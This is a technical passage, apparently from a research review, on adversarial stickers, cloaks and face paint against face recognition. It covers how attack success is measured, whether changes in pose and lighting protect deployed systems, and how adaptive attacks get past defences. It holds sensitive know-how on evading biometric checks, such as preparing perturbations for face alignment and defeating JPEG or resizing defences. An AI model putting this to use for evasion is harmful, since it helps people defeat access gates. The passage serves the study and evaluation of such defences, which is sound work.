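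In a separate test, average protection rose from 68.8% with two synthetic pictures to 75.0% with eight, but only to 75.8% with 64. Eight real photos worked no better than eight synthetic ones on models not used in the tuning, so the generator seems to provide useful variation. The study didn't vary pose, light and expression one at a time, so the gain could come from any of them.

Yahn and colleagues also applied noise, blur, JPEG compression and changes of brightness and contrast to masked photos of ordinary people, using masks tuned on ArcFace. They conclude that the masks remain effective on other models, although the amount of protection lost depends on the model and the change. Blur weakened protection less with CosFace than with one of the other models. The paper charts these results without listing the rates. Brightening a finished file changes the face and mask together, so the test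 provides little evidence about a later photo taken in brighter light.

### Published photos stay fixed while models improve

Someone who has posted a cloaked photo can't change the copy a company has already collected, while someone who wears a sticker can print a new one when the recognition system changes. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue that lasting protection from cloaking is therefore unrealistic, because the company can later choose any model, including one that didn't exist when the photo was posted. Ageing won't soon make the old photos useless either, since a system can match a person of 30 to photos taken at 20.

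Researchers tested Fawkes and LowKey on the FaceScrub dataset. For each of 20 celebrities in turn, they cloaked 70% of the person's photos and left the rest uncloaked to stand in for photos taken later. On WebFace, an older model, the tools raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then ran the tools on photos of 265 other people and trained WebFace to give the cloaked and original versions similar embeddings. The retrained model recognised users of either tool as reliably as anyone else.

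A company could also wait for a better model. The original Fawkes worked only on WebFace, the model its developers used for tuning. Version 1.0 caused a newer model, Celeb1M, to make errors on 100% of new photos, but it failed on MagFace and on a face recognition model that the researchers built from CLIP. LowKey worked on MagFace, but the CLIP model made errors on only 16% of LowKey users' photos, compared with about 8% of photos without cloaks.

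These dates only partly support the argument, because MagFace came out in March 2021, after the original Fawkes but a month before version 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The tests therefore show that cloaks can fail on models their developers hadn't used, whether or not those models came later. A company can still exploit this weakness by waiting and searching old photos with each new model.

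The experiment also separates the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the images. All the faces were already aligned and at a fixed size, and the later photos were the same for every model. With Celeb1M, version 1.0 of Fawkes worked on all of those photos despite the ordinary variation among them, but it failed when the model changed. Croft and colleagues kept the same model, ArcFace, and changed the face detector, which made LowKey fail on the same portraits. Neither experiment measured how well cloaks work when the later photo has an angle or lighting unlike anything in the stored set.

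### Replies to the objection

Shan and colleagues conceded that Fawkes was not future-proof, but they expected cloaks to improve as recognition systems did. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues answered that an improved cloak can protect only photos that the company hasn't yet collected. They gave half of a user's photos the original Fawkes cloak and half the version 1.0 cloak. The error rate on Celeb1M was 6%, compared with 100% when every photo had the version 1.0 cloak, because the half with the weaker original cloak was enough to identify the user.

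A single uncloaked photo also greatly reduced protection, and most people already have such photos online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say second accounts don't solve this, because a company can limit itself to pictures posted before cloaking tools existed.

Wang and colleagues argue that retraining would require someone to label protected photos by hand, which is impractical for a large search engine. But the method that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used needs no hand labeling, because the company runs the cloaking software on a public set of photos that already have names. A company could do the same with Protego, whose code is public, though it would have to compute a texture for each person in the set.

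A new face recognition model can be vulnerable to new cloaks and still recognise faces in photos protected with old ones. In the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that protective perturbations will still apply to new systems, because models trained by gradient descent remain vulnerable to small perturbations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that their CLIP model has such vulnerabilities and that someone could design a cloak for it. Zhang and colleagues also list changes of recognition model and software that restores a nearly clean face among the main weaknesses of face cloaks, and they want standard tests to include both.

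Cloaks might be harder to train against if each user's cloak depended on a secret random choice, because a company couldn't learn to resist them just by running the public software on other people's photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe designing such a cloak as an open problem, and say it would still be vulnerable to a company that waits for a better model. Cloaks may protect someone with few existing photos for a time, but that person can't test them against a company's private model or find out when they stop working.

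## How the loss of attack success is measured

Zheng and colleagues report similarity scores for their stickers, Shen and colleagues report success rates, and the studies of cloaks report recall or protection rates. The same photos can show a large loss of attack success on one measure and none on another.

### Success rates and similarity scores

Suppose ten frames of the man wearing his sticker at his desk score 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.29, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.39 and 0.44 against his stored photo, and ten corridor frames each score 0.10 higher than the corresponding desk frame. The table shows how often he evades a match at five decision thresholds.

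| Threshold | Desk (%) | Corridor (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.40 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The scores are the same in every row, but the measured loss ranges from 0 to 40 points. The loss is small at a threshold of 0.20 because the sticker barely worked at the desk, and zero at 0.60 because it worked by a wide margin in both places. The ArcFace thresholds that Komkov and Petiushko quote span the last three rows, so laboratories testing the same sticker could report any of those losses.

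*Adversarial examples in the physical world* shows how much the measured loss can depend on the definition of success. The researchers printed perturbed pictures of everyday objects and photographed the prints with a phone. In one set, a single gradient step had changed each pixel by up to 4 levels, and every file had fooled the classifier before printing. After photographing, 68% of the attacks still succeeded if the classifier's first answer only had to be wrong, but just 9% did if the right answer also had to be missing from its top five.

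Reporting scores avoids the choice of threshold, but an average can also hide how much scores vary between frames. An average of 0.40 could come from frames that all score about 0.40, or from half at 0.20 and half at 0.60. Scores from different models aren't directly comparable either, because pairs of strangers may typically score higher on one model than on another. One remedy is to replace each score with the share of comparisons between strangers that score at least as high, which has the same meaning on any model.

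The definition of success can also change within a single study. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to design patterned glasses. In their digital tests, an impersonation counted as successful only if the recognition model gave the target a probability above 0.92. In the physical tests, they measured the share of video frames in which the model classified the wearer as the target, with no minimum probability. Subtracting the physical rate from the digital rate would therefore understate how much the attack lost through printing and filming.

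### The destruction rate

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* introduced the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after a given change. Let C(x) be 1 if the system recognises image x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For a perturbation δ and an image change T, the destruction rate is

d = Σ C(x) · [1 − C(x + δ)] · C(T(x + δ)) / Σ C(x) · [1 − C(x + δ)],

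where both sums run over all the test images. The denominator counts images that the system recognised before the attack but not after it. The numerator counts those that it recognises again after the change.

The destruction rate counts only the attacks that stop working, whereas a drop in the success rate is also affected by new successes. Suppose a perturbation works on 60 of 100 photos, and compressing them ruins 20 of those attacks but makes 15 others succeed. The success rate falls by only 5 points, to 55%, while the destruction rate is 33%. With the printed pictures, for randomly chosen images and single-step perturbations of up to 16 levels, the classifier labeled 36% of the perturbed images correctly both before and after photography, yet the destruction rate was 12.5%. This is because some images were classified correctly only after being photographed, and about as many were classified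 correctly only before.

The formula for the destruction rate has no term for T(x), the unperturbed image after the same change, so it counts a failure caused by a poor picture as an attack that survived. Lu and colleagues used this rate to compare viewing distances, taking a higher rate to mean a less effective perturbation. One of their attacks fooled the detector on every stop-sign file. In the printed versions, almost none of the attack's own effect remained at 1.5 metres, where the detector also missed far more of the clean prints than at 0.5 metres. The destruction rate still makes the attack appear about as effective at both distances.

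Impersonation needs a different formula because the rate, as defined, counts an attack as destroyed only when the system identifies the attacker correctly again. An attacker who no longer matches the target but is still mistaken for a third person would count as successful.

The destruction rate also depends on which images are tested. The researchers repeated their photography test with images on which the attack had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence. The rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for single-step attacks, but for attacks built up in many small steps, it rose from 40% to 60% with one method and from 72% to 88% with another. The researchers suggest that these multi-step methods reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel changes, which the camera then disrupts.

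### Benign controls

A benign control makes it possible to subtract the effect that a condition has by itself. Let b be the score of the bare face and a the score with the sticker. For dodging, the sticker's loss of effect is

(b at the desk − a at the desk) − (b in the corridor − a in the corridor).

In the earlier example, the sticker lowered the man's score from 0.62 to 0.32 at his desk and from 0.55 to 0.37 in the corridor. His score with the sticker was only 0.05 higher in the corridor, but the sticker's effect shrank by 0.12, from 0.30 to 0.18.

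The results for photographed prints show how much a control can matter. After photography, 7% of the attacks still worked when they used the weakest perturbations from the method that steers towards the least likely label. The classifier also got 8% of the photographed clean images wrong, so there is no sign that any of the attack's effect survived.

*AdvScene* applies a similar correction to success rates by measuring attack gain, the failure rate with a patch minus the failure rate without it in the same views. The gain can't exceed the match rate without the patch. Suppose a system misses the man's bare face in 2% of desk frames and 60% of corridor frames, and the sticker raises these rates to 90% and 95%. The gain drops from 88 to 35 points, mostly because there were fewer matches to prevent in the corridor. If the sticker never causes a match, it prevented 90% of the matches the system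 would otherwise have made at the desk and 88% of those in the corridor, so it barely weakened.

To tell whether a computed pattern matters, researchers need to compare it with an unoptimised pattern as well as a bare face. Any sticker or pair of glasses covers skin, and errors this causes could otherwise be credited to the optimisation. Sharif and colleagues digitally added glasses with an unoptimised pattern to test photos. One network, trained to recognise 143 people, misidentified about 14% of ordinary test photos and 22% of those with the glasses. Another failed on 27% of photos with the glasses, but on at most 5% after the researchers retrained it on faces wearing them.

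### Frames, videos and people

Zheng and colleagues' 5,880 images came from roughly 168 recordings of ten people, at about 35 frames per recording. The frames of one video share a wearer, a print and a placement on the forehead. If the sticker sits 3 millimetres too high, it does so in all 35, so the frames tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between any two frames is r, then n frames carry about as much information as

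n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r at 0.8, 35 frames are worth about 1.2 independent trials.

Suppose ten volunteers each make one 35-frame video, and a dodging attack works in every frame for eight of them and in no frame for the other two. The success rate is 80% whether we count frames or people. Treating all 350 frames as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 84%, while treating only the ten people as independent gives about 44% to 97%.

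The correlation also affects how a per-frame success rate translates to a whole walk past a camera. If the man's sticker works in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, he gets through 35 frames without a match only 2.5% of the time. If the sticker instead works in either all the frames of a walk or none of them, he gets through on 90% of his walks. Variation between frames therefore makes it harder to avoid a match, but it helps an impersonator, who may need only one frame to match.

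Sharif and colleagues tested their printed glasses on three members of their team, who each attempted dodging and impersonation against four networks. In the pose tests, the wearers kept a fixed distance and a neutral expression while moving their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. The researchers kept every third frame, or about 75 per attack. The movement and the skipped frames make the images more varied than those of someone sitting still. The 24 attacks produced about 1,800 images, but these show only three people, too few to measure how much the results would vary between wearers.

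The researchers also modelled pose and light in the optimisation. Green dots on a 3D-printed frame let the software align the pattern with the glasses in each of the 45 photos of a wearer. For light, they fitted cubic polynomials that predict the glasses' colours at one brightness from their colours at another. Gradient descent then adjusted the pattern using gradients computed through these polynomials.

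Measuring how pose and light affect the results is a separate step. One suitable method for video is a mixed-effects logistic regression, such as

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × yaw + β₂ × pitch + β₃ × brightness + u,

where p is the chance that the attack works in a frame and the angles are measured without regard to direction. Each of β₁ to β₃ estimates the effect of one condition with the others held constant. The term u is an offset for each wearer, which captures what that person's frames have in common. A regression without it would treat every frame as new evidence and overstate its certainty.

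### One part of the attacker's knowledge at a time

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows both the value and the risk of changing one factor at a time. It separately varied whether the attacker knew a recognition model's architecture (the layout of its network) and whether the attacker knew the photos used to train it. An attacker who didn't know one or both built a substitute model, tuned the perturbation on it and then tried the perturbation on the real model. The table gives dodging success rates in per cent for models that choose among 100 people, with one test photo per person.

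| Attack and target | Knows neither | Knows training photos | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, FaceNet | 1 | 1 | 92 | 100 |
| Glasses, FaceNet | 13 | 16 | 90 | 100 |
| Stickers, 101-layer ArcFace | 4 | 4 | 8 | 95 |
| Slight changes to all pixels, 50-layer ArcFace | 87 | 90 | 81 | 99 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training photos, and the FaceNet results clearly support this. Against the larger ArcFace model, however, knowing either one alone added almost nothing to the stickers' success rate, while knowing both raised it to 95%. If the experiment had never changed both at once, neither would have seemed to matter much. Pose and light could combine in the same way, so tests also need trials that change both together.

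The columns also differ in how many architectures the attacker used. Attackers who didn't know the target's architecture used four substitutes at once, while those who knew it used only that one. Attacking several models together often produces perturbations that work on a wider range of models, which may explain why knowing the architecture reduced success in the last row. The substitute training photos showed the same 100 people and came from the same collection as the real ones, so the study may understate the value of knowing the real photos. Attackers who knew both the architecture and the training photos had the target model itself.

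The researchers define attack success as one minus accuracy, so ordinary recognition errors count as successes. The 1% success rate for stickers on FaceNet comes from a single photo, which the model might have got wrong even without the sticker. The researchers drew the stickers and glasses digitally, so these rates don't include any loss from printing them or photographing them with a camera.

### Face paint in simulation and on people

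Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested their face-paint patterns in three stages. First, they overlaid computed patterns on LFW photos at 40% opacity. Then they used GPT-5.2, through the ChatGPT website, to draw the patterns onto 92 photos of 32 people. Finally, three painters applied a random pattern and two optimised ones to 20 volunteers, taking 5 to 10 minutes per pattern.

The researchers photographed each volunteer in five poses and at two distances, bare-faced and with each of the three patterns, which produced 800 photos. Volunteers who normally wear glasses posed both with and without them, which brought the total to 1,120. The table gives mean recognition accuracy, so lower numbers mean a more effective pattern.

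| Stage | No pattern | Random pattern | Stripes | Chevrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | – | – | 0.689 | 0.292 |
| Generated images | 0.99 | 0.880 | 0.693 | 0.262 |
| Painted faces | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.828 | 0.802 |

The overlay averages cover four recognition models and the others cover ten. For the four models tested at all three stages, accuracy with the chevrons was 0.292 on overlays, 0.302 on generated images and 0.762 on painted faces. The generated images therefore gave nearly the same result as the overlays, and almost all of the increase came between the generated images and the real paint.

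Domain shift is unlikely to be the only cause of that gap, because the volunteers' evenly lit, same-day photos were easier to match than the LFW ones. Accuracy without a pattern doesn't show this difference, since it was close to 1 in both sets. For example, two unpainted photos of the same person might have a similarity score of 0.5 in LFW and 0.8 in the volunteers' set. The system would match both pairs, but the paint would have to lower the 0.8 much further to prevent a match.

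The random pattern gives a hint about the size of this effect. Nobody had tuned it on any images, so a mismatch with crafting conditions can't explain why it lowered accuracy by about 11 points on the generated images but by less than 5 in paint. The chevrons' effect fell from 73 points to 19. Easier photos probably explain part of both drops, though the painters may also have applied weaker colours or covered less of the face than the image generator did.

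The researchers conclude that simulation overestimates how well the attack works but generally preserves the order of patterns and models. The three painted patterns did keep their order, but the chevrons' lead over the stripes shrank from 43 points on the generated images to less than 3 on the volunteers. The stripes also worked slightly better on three of the ten models, although the chevrons had worked better on all ten in simulation. With only 20 volunteers, the chevrons' remaining lead could be due to chance.

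The ranking of the models changed more. IResNet18 recognised 17% of the chevron images from the generator, which placed it fifth from the bottom, but 97% of the painted ones, the best result of any model. The rank correlation between the two stages, calculated from the published accuracies for the chevrons, is about 0.38, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With ten models, chance could easily produce a value that large. The FaceNet models did badly at both stages. Simulation may help to choose promising patterns, but it predicted poorly which models would recognise painted faces.

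### Rebuilding a real scene

*AdvScene*, which places patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes, maps each patch's "operational envelope", the range of views in which it works. For each scene, the researchers vary nine camera settings one at a time, which gives 2,457 views.

To check the method, they printed patches, attached them to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photos of each. The patches succeeded in 45.3% of the photos and in 46.0% of renderings from the same positions. The researchers call this 99.3% consistency, which is 100% minus the difference between the two rates. A simpler simulation, which warped a flat picture of the patch and pasted it into the view, gave a success rate of 51.7% and a consistency of 93.5%. Consistency is a lenient measure, because a program that ignored the images and always predicted a 50% success rate would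 score 95%.

The results for separate views are more informative than the overall rate, in which overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. Within 1 metre and at angles of at least 45 degrees, the printed patches almost never worked. The 3D scene predicted this correctly, but the flat simulation predicted 60% success because it kept too much of the patch visible. Beyond 3 metres, the 3D scene also overestimated success, predicting 42% in nearly frontal views, where the real rate was 25%, and 35% at moderate angles, where it was 20%. The researchers therefore base their main conclusions on short and medium distances.

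The method could help face studies test many more camera angles than a volunteer can sit through. However, it assumes a still, rigid surface and leaves out changes in lighting, so it would not cover facial expressions or a dim corridor. Like the frames of a video, the views also share a patch and an object, so the 2,457 renderings are not independent tests.

### Shared tests

Studies are easier to compare when they use the same images. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested the entrants' recognition systems on one hidden set, so no team could tune its system to the exact test images. The set had 11,000 pairs of clean photos of the same person and 100,000 pairs of different people, plus attacked versions. The organisers made the attacks without access to the entries.

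The systems also differed in ordinary accuracy on the shared set, with equal-error rates without any attack ranging from 4.1% for the winning entry to 39.2% for the last-placed one. One attack drew a grid of black lines over the face, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts against the last-placed system and 71% against the winner. The last-placed system therefore had the highest robustness score against the grid, calculated as (1 − equal-error rate) × (1 − attack success rate), even though its equal-error rate under that attack was 43%, compared with 24% for the winner.

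The grid involved no optimisation, but it fooled the winning system 71% of the time, compared with 14% for one of the gradient-based dodging attacks. This is another reason to compare an adversarial pattern with an ordinary obstruction. The competition used good-quality images similar to visa photos and applied every attack to the image files, so it did not test the effects of pose, lighting or distance. A physical version would need the same stickers, wearers and cameras for every team, which is harder to arrange than sharing files.

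### A design that isolates one factor

A researcher could measure how much a ceiling camera's angle weakens an adversarial sticker by keeping the wearer still and moving the camera along an arc centred on the face. Tilting the head instead would also change how the light falls on it. Zheng and colleagues' camera rail covered only a few degrees, but a longer one could reach 30 degrees or more. At each angle, the researcher would photograph the face bare, with the adversarial sticker, and with a sticker that has the same colours in scrambled positions. The researcher would run all the photos through one model, with thresholds fixed beforehand on other images.

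This would show how much of its effect the sticker loses but not why, because a steep view might weaken even a sticker designed for it. To separate the effect of the view from the effect of tuning for the wrong one, the researcher could make two stickers for each person, one tuned from the front and one from 30 degrees above, and test both at both angles. Croft and colleagues tested face detectors in the same way, combining each of the attacker's choices with each of the system's. Suppose the frontal sticker lowers the score by 0.30 from the front and 0.15 from above, while the other sticker lowers it by 0.24 from above. The harder view then accounts for 0.06 of the frontal sticker's 0.15 loss, and tuning for the wrong view accounts for the other 0.09. Repeating every combination in dimmer light would show whether angle and light make each other's effects worse.

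Each volunteer should remove and reapply the stickers between sessions, so that one crooked placement doesn't decide that person's result. The researcher would average each person's frames within each condition before comparing people. If the loss varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.10, the study needs a little over 30 volunteers for an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 0.05. With ten volunteers, the average loss would have to be about 0.10 to be detected as reliably, however long the videos were.

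## Whether the shift protects deployed systems

The losses described so far suggest that working face recognition systems are safer than laboratory success rates imply. The argument runs as follows:

1. Deployment images differ from crafting images.
2. The difference removes most of an attack's success.
3. The attacker can't anticipate or control the difference.
4. Deployed systems are therefore protected.

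Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that changes in distance and angle would stop most adversarial perturbations on stop signs from working. "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" partly rebutted this with a 3D-printed turtle that was misclassified from many angles. In face recognition, attack and deployment images do differ, but they differ much less at a passport gate, where people stand still in front of a well-lit camera, than in a corridor.

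### How much success the difference removes

Once printed, Shen and colleagues' stickers almost entirely stopped working for impersonation against ArcFace, as expected if domain shift protects deployed systems. But most dodging attempts still worked, so the shift does not protect against a wearer who only wants to avoid a match.

Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, measured the loss for altered photo files. Studies of photo cloaks often shrink the whole photo to the recognition model's input size, although a working system would align and crop the face first. They ran the same altered portraits through both procedures without recomputing anything.

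The table shows how often MIM, the momentum method that Croft and colleagues also tested, prevented a match as the limit on pixel changes increased. The rates are percentages averaged over four recognition models, each attacked with perturbations tuned on the other three.

| Largest change per pixel (levels) | 8 | 12 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photo resized | 3.2 | 25.2 | 59.6 | 84.5 | 93.2 | 96.3 |
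| Face aligned and cropped | 0.5 | 14.2 | 37.4 | 64.4 | 82.5 | 91.1 |

Aligning and cropping the face removed 82% of the weakest attack's success but only 5% of the strongest one's. Yet it raised the average similarity score by nearly the same amount each time, between 0.03 and 0.04. As in the earlier threshold example, an attack that pushes the score well past the threshold loses little success. A printed sticker can do that because it can change pixels much more.

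The researchers also tested two methods that add computed make-up to portraits for impersonation. With thresholds matched to each procedure, aligning and cropping the photos lowered one method's success rate by 1.3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error, and raised the other's by 8.1. Both were weak attacks, succeeding less than 15% of the time on whole photos, but this shift didn't make them weaker.

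### Who controls the conditions

An attacker seldom has the weights of a commercial model. Kilany and Mahfouz give this as a reason to doubt that white-box attacks are realistic, and add that developers may have trained their models against them. But a camera's position and lighting are harder to keep secret than a model's weights, and in some deployments the attacker can choose the capture conditions.

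Users at an access gate remove much of the shift themselves, because they choose when to step up and then face the camera and hold still, as everyone must. An impersonator can therefore prepare for a narrow range of poses and distances. In AT3D's tests of printed face pieces, one phone or access-control device accepted 23 of 50 attackers. Attempt limits and a guard who can notice a printed face piece protect a gate better than the shift does.

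The operator of a street camera chooses its height, lens and direction, but can't control the weather or where people look. Someone trying to dodge the camera can't choose which frame the system uses, and he doesn't learn whether it matched him, so he can't correct a sticker that isn't working. However, he can often see the camera, and expectation over transformation needs only a range of likely angles. Choosing the steepest angle may not help the operator, because it would also lower the genuine score and so make dodging easier. Adding cameras may work better. If he has an independent 90% chance of evading each camera, he has a 59% chance of passing five unrecognised.

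People whose photos end up in a face search engine have the least control over how their images are processed, because the search company chooses the face detector, crop and recognition model after the photos are posted and can change them later. Parlayıcı and colleagues sent altered portraits to Face++, a commercial face comparison service. Of the portraits altered with MIM, 72% avoided a match in a laboratory test that resized whole photos, but only 13% did on the service. A laboratory test with alignment and cropping also gave 13%. The service's recognition model is unknown, so the gap between 72% and 13% can't be attributed to the shift alone. Whatever the cause, a drop like this helps a search company match people who don't want to be found.

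### Several attempts

A success rate of 30% may look like good protection until the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.30, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Limiting the attacker to three attempts only lowers this to 66%. To keep the chance over five attempts below 5%, the operator would need to reduce the success rate of each attempt to about 1%.

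Real attempts are correlated because an impersonator returns with the same face and printed pattern, against the same model and threshold. Suppose half of all impersonators have a 55% chance per attempt and the other half have 5%. The average is still 30%, but only about 60% of impersonators succeed within five attempts, because most of the second group keep failing. If the attack either always or never works for a given person, the share who succeed stays at 30% however many times they retry.

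Changing the conditions between attempts makes the attempts less alike. Shen and colleagues' impersonation stickers against ArcFace worked best when the stickered side of the face was towards the camera and never worked when it was turned away. An average over poses would therefore understate the risk at a gate that lets users choose their pose.

### Creating a shift on purpose

An operator can also add a shift deliberately, for example by resizing every image to a random size and placing it at a random position in a larger frame. A perturbation tuned to exact pixels then lands somewhere different each time.

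A very small movement can spoil an attack. When Parlayıcı and colleagues moved the points where resizing samples the photo by half an output pixel, MIM's success rate against one model fell from 66% to 10.5%. But their earlier attack, which concentrates its changes on the face and uses mostly coarse patterns, lost at most 3.5 percentage points on any model.

MIM itself became much more stable when the researchers computed its pattern at half the photo's resolution and then enlarged it. Averaged over four models, the half-pixel shift then lowered its success rate by 4.5 points instead of 30. The coarser version also succeeded slightly more often before the shift (63% against 59%), so in this test the attacker did not have to accept a lower success rate to get past the defence.

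Recompression is another option, but it can remove facial detail along with the perturbation, as JPEG 2000 did in the tests at file sizes below one kilobyte.

Allowing retries makes an attack easier, but requiring several photos to match can make it harder. Suppose a gate requires a match in three photos and an impersonation has a 30% chance of working in each. The chance of passing all three is 2.7% if the results are independent, but 30% if the attack always works in either all three or none. Photos from widely different angles should bring the chance closer to 2.7%, because a pattern that works from the front may fail from the side. However, the make-up designed by An and colleagues passed in all four poses shown, so a pattern spread over the whole face may survive this test.

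A bright lamp at the gate would wash out a projected pattern but not a printed sticker. If the light is even and frontal, it may help the sticker by making the gate resemble the room where the attacker took the photos used to design it.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that anyone proposing a defence must test it against an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient hard to compute or follow without removing the errors it would have led an attacker to. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

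One of the six was a defence that enlarged each photo to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and padded it to 331, which allows more than 12,000 versions of every photo. When its developers tested it with an attack tuned on a small set of these versions, the classifier still labelled 32.8% of images correctly. They thought an attack on many more versions would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, which does not need to cover every version. Accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

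JPEG compression poses a different problem for the attacker. Because it rounds values, a tiny pixel change usually leaves the compressed image exactly as it was, and the gradient is zero. But the compressed image g(x) looks much like the original x. The attacker can therefore run the real compression when computing the classifier's output f(g(x)), and pretend that g changes nothing when computing the gradient:

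∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Athalye and colleagues used this approximation against JPEG and combined it with random sampling when a defence was also random. They tested five image transformations, including cropping and JPEG. The strongest had kept accuracy above 60% in its developers' tests, but the attack reduced that accuracy to 0%.

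The approximation works less well when the defence redraws the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that blur and JPEG barely change a clean image, while purifiers based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, change its structure. Other attacks can still succeed against these purifiers. *TARO* (2026) lists results for small pictures of objects in which an attack that averaged over random variation reduced accuracy to 0% for an undefended classifier and to 51% for one with a diffusion purifier. The purifier also lowered accuracy on clean pictures, from 94.8% to 91.4%.

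A defence that fails against attackers who can set every pixel and have the classifier's weights might still stop someone using a sticker in front of a camera, who has neither advantage. But its developers can't claim this unless they test the defence with a sticker designed to get past it.

### Prepared attackers in tests on faces

In the closest recent test on face recognition, the attacker knew the preprocessing but not the recognition model. Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment and cropping in the optimisation, so gradient descent tuned each portrait on what the model would receive. At every step they moved the landmarks slightly at random, because face detectors disagree about where the eyes and mouth are. They used the aligned crop in half of the steps, on average, and the whole photo in the rest.

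The table shows dodging success rates in per cent, at thresholds that allow 1% false matches. None of the attacks used the three newer models for tuning.

| Attack and target | Unprepared, whole photo | Unprepared, aligned crop | Prepared, aligned crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM, four older models | 54.8 | 24.4 | 74.6 |
| The researchers' own attack, four older models | 92.9 | 86.0 | 98.2 |
| MIM, three newer models | 40.9 | 1.9 | 47.3 |
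| The researchers' own attack, three newer models | 75.5 | 35.1 | 83.9 |

MIM has a success rate of only 1.9% against the newer models when the attacker doesn't prepare for alignment, but preparing for it makes the attack more effective. The preparation also worked with a face detector that the researchers hadn't used for tuning. On Face++, preparing for alignment raised the two attacks' success rates by 27 and 43 percentage points.

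An attacker can benefit without knowing the exact alignment. Against the older models, randomly rescaling the image during optimisation raised the success rate of the researchers' own attack from 86.0% to 92.2%, about half of the full gain.

Most of these rates come from comparing an altered portrait with its own original, so the researchers also matched altered portraits of 142 celebrities against other photos of the same people. In that test, alignment lowered the rate for unprepared MIM by 27.5 points and for prepared MIM by about one, so preparing also helped when the comparison photo wasn't the original.

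These results are strong evidence that attackers can prepare for a standard face recognition pipeline. They don't show how well a printed sticker would work against a defence built to stop it, because alignment is an ordinary part of face recognition that wasn't added to stop attacks, and the portraits never passed through a camera.

The nearest evidence on defences that find a visible patch and erase or smooth it comes from person detectors. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences and designed adaptive attacks against those without a mathematical guarantee. Some defences were easy to evade. One looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so the attacker only has to make the patch smoother.

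A defence called PAD resisted attacks well, apparently because it relies on a large image-segmentation model that is hard to optimise against. It took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too long for a gate. In photographs of printed patches, PAD also tended to misclassify people as patches and remove them from the image.

### The cost to genuine users

Almost everyone who uses a gate is who they claim to be, so even a small rise in false rejections affects far more people than attacks do. Kilany and Mahfouz note that some systems purify only the images they flag as possibly adversarial, because purifying every face would cause many false rejections.

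The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures how often commercial algorithms fail to match two photos of the same person. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported results from these tests in March 2026. On border photos, the algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 missed 1.08% of genuine pairs at a threshold that allows one false match in a million. At that rate, a gate with 10,000 genuine users a day would turn away about 108 of them on the first attempt. A defence that added one percentage point to the miss rate would turn away another 100 a day, even when nobody attacked the gate.

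A second attempt helps someone who moved during the first photo, but it may not help someone whose face has changed. In 2019, NIST reported that the best algorithms missed close to 0.1% of people when they searched good portraits of up to 12 million people. The remaining errors came mostly from ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. For at least 5% of images, the search often found the right person, but with a score too weak to tell a true match from a false one. A defence that lowers genuine scores would reject these people first. For example, if the threshold is 0.40, someone who scores 0.42 fails if recompression lowers the score by 0.03.

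The errors may also affect some groups more than others. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, compressing faces to 1,024 bytes with JPEG 2000 widened the gap in error rates between people of different skin tones by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on three recognition models. No other format widened it by more than 1.7 points.

NIST also ranks algorithms on faces turned by at least 45 degrees. An algorithm from the company ROC ranked fourth on police portraits and fifth on border photos but 14th on turned faces, according to Biometric Update. An operator can't work out from these ranks how many more people the system would miss at a steep camera angle. NIST (2020) noted that a few algorithms could match side views to frontal photos nearly as accurately as the best algorithms of about 2010 matched frontal photos to each other.

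Better pose tolerance should help the operator of the corridor camera in two ways. The system would miss fewer genuine matches at steep angles. The man's score without the sticker would also stay higher at those angles, so the weakened sticker would have to lower it by more to prevent a match.

A gate can instead refuse bad photos. In a separate evaluation, NIST found that all the submitted programs had some success at measuring image quality, most often properties such as pitch, yaw and the distance between the eyes. Asking for a new photo when the head is turned or too far away spares genuine users a false rejection. But the recognition model then receives mostly close, frontal photos, much like the images used to craft most published attacks, which removes the shift that was supposed to protect the gate.
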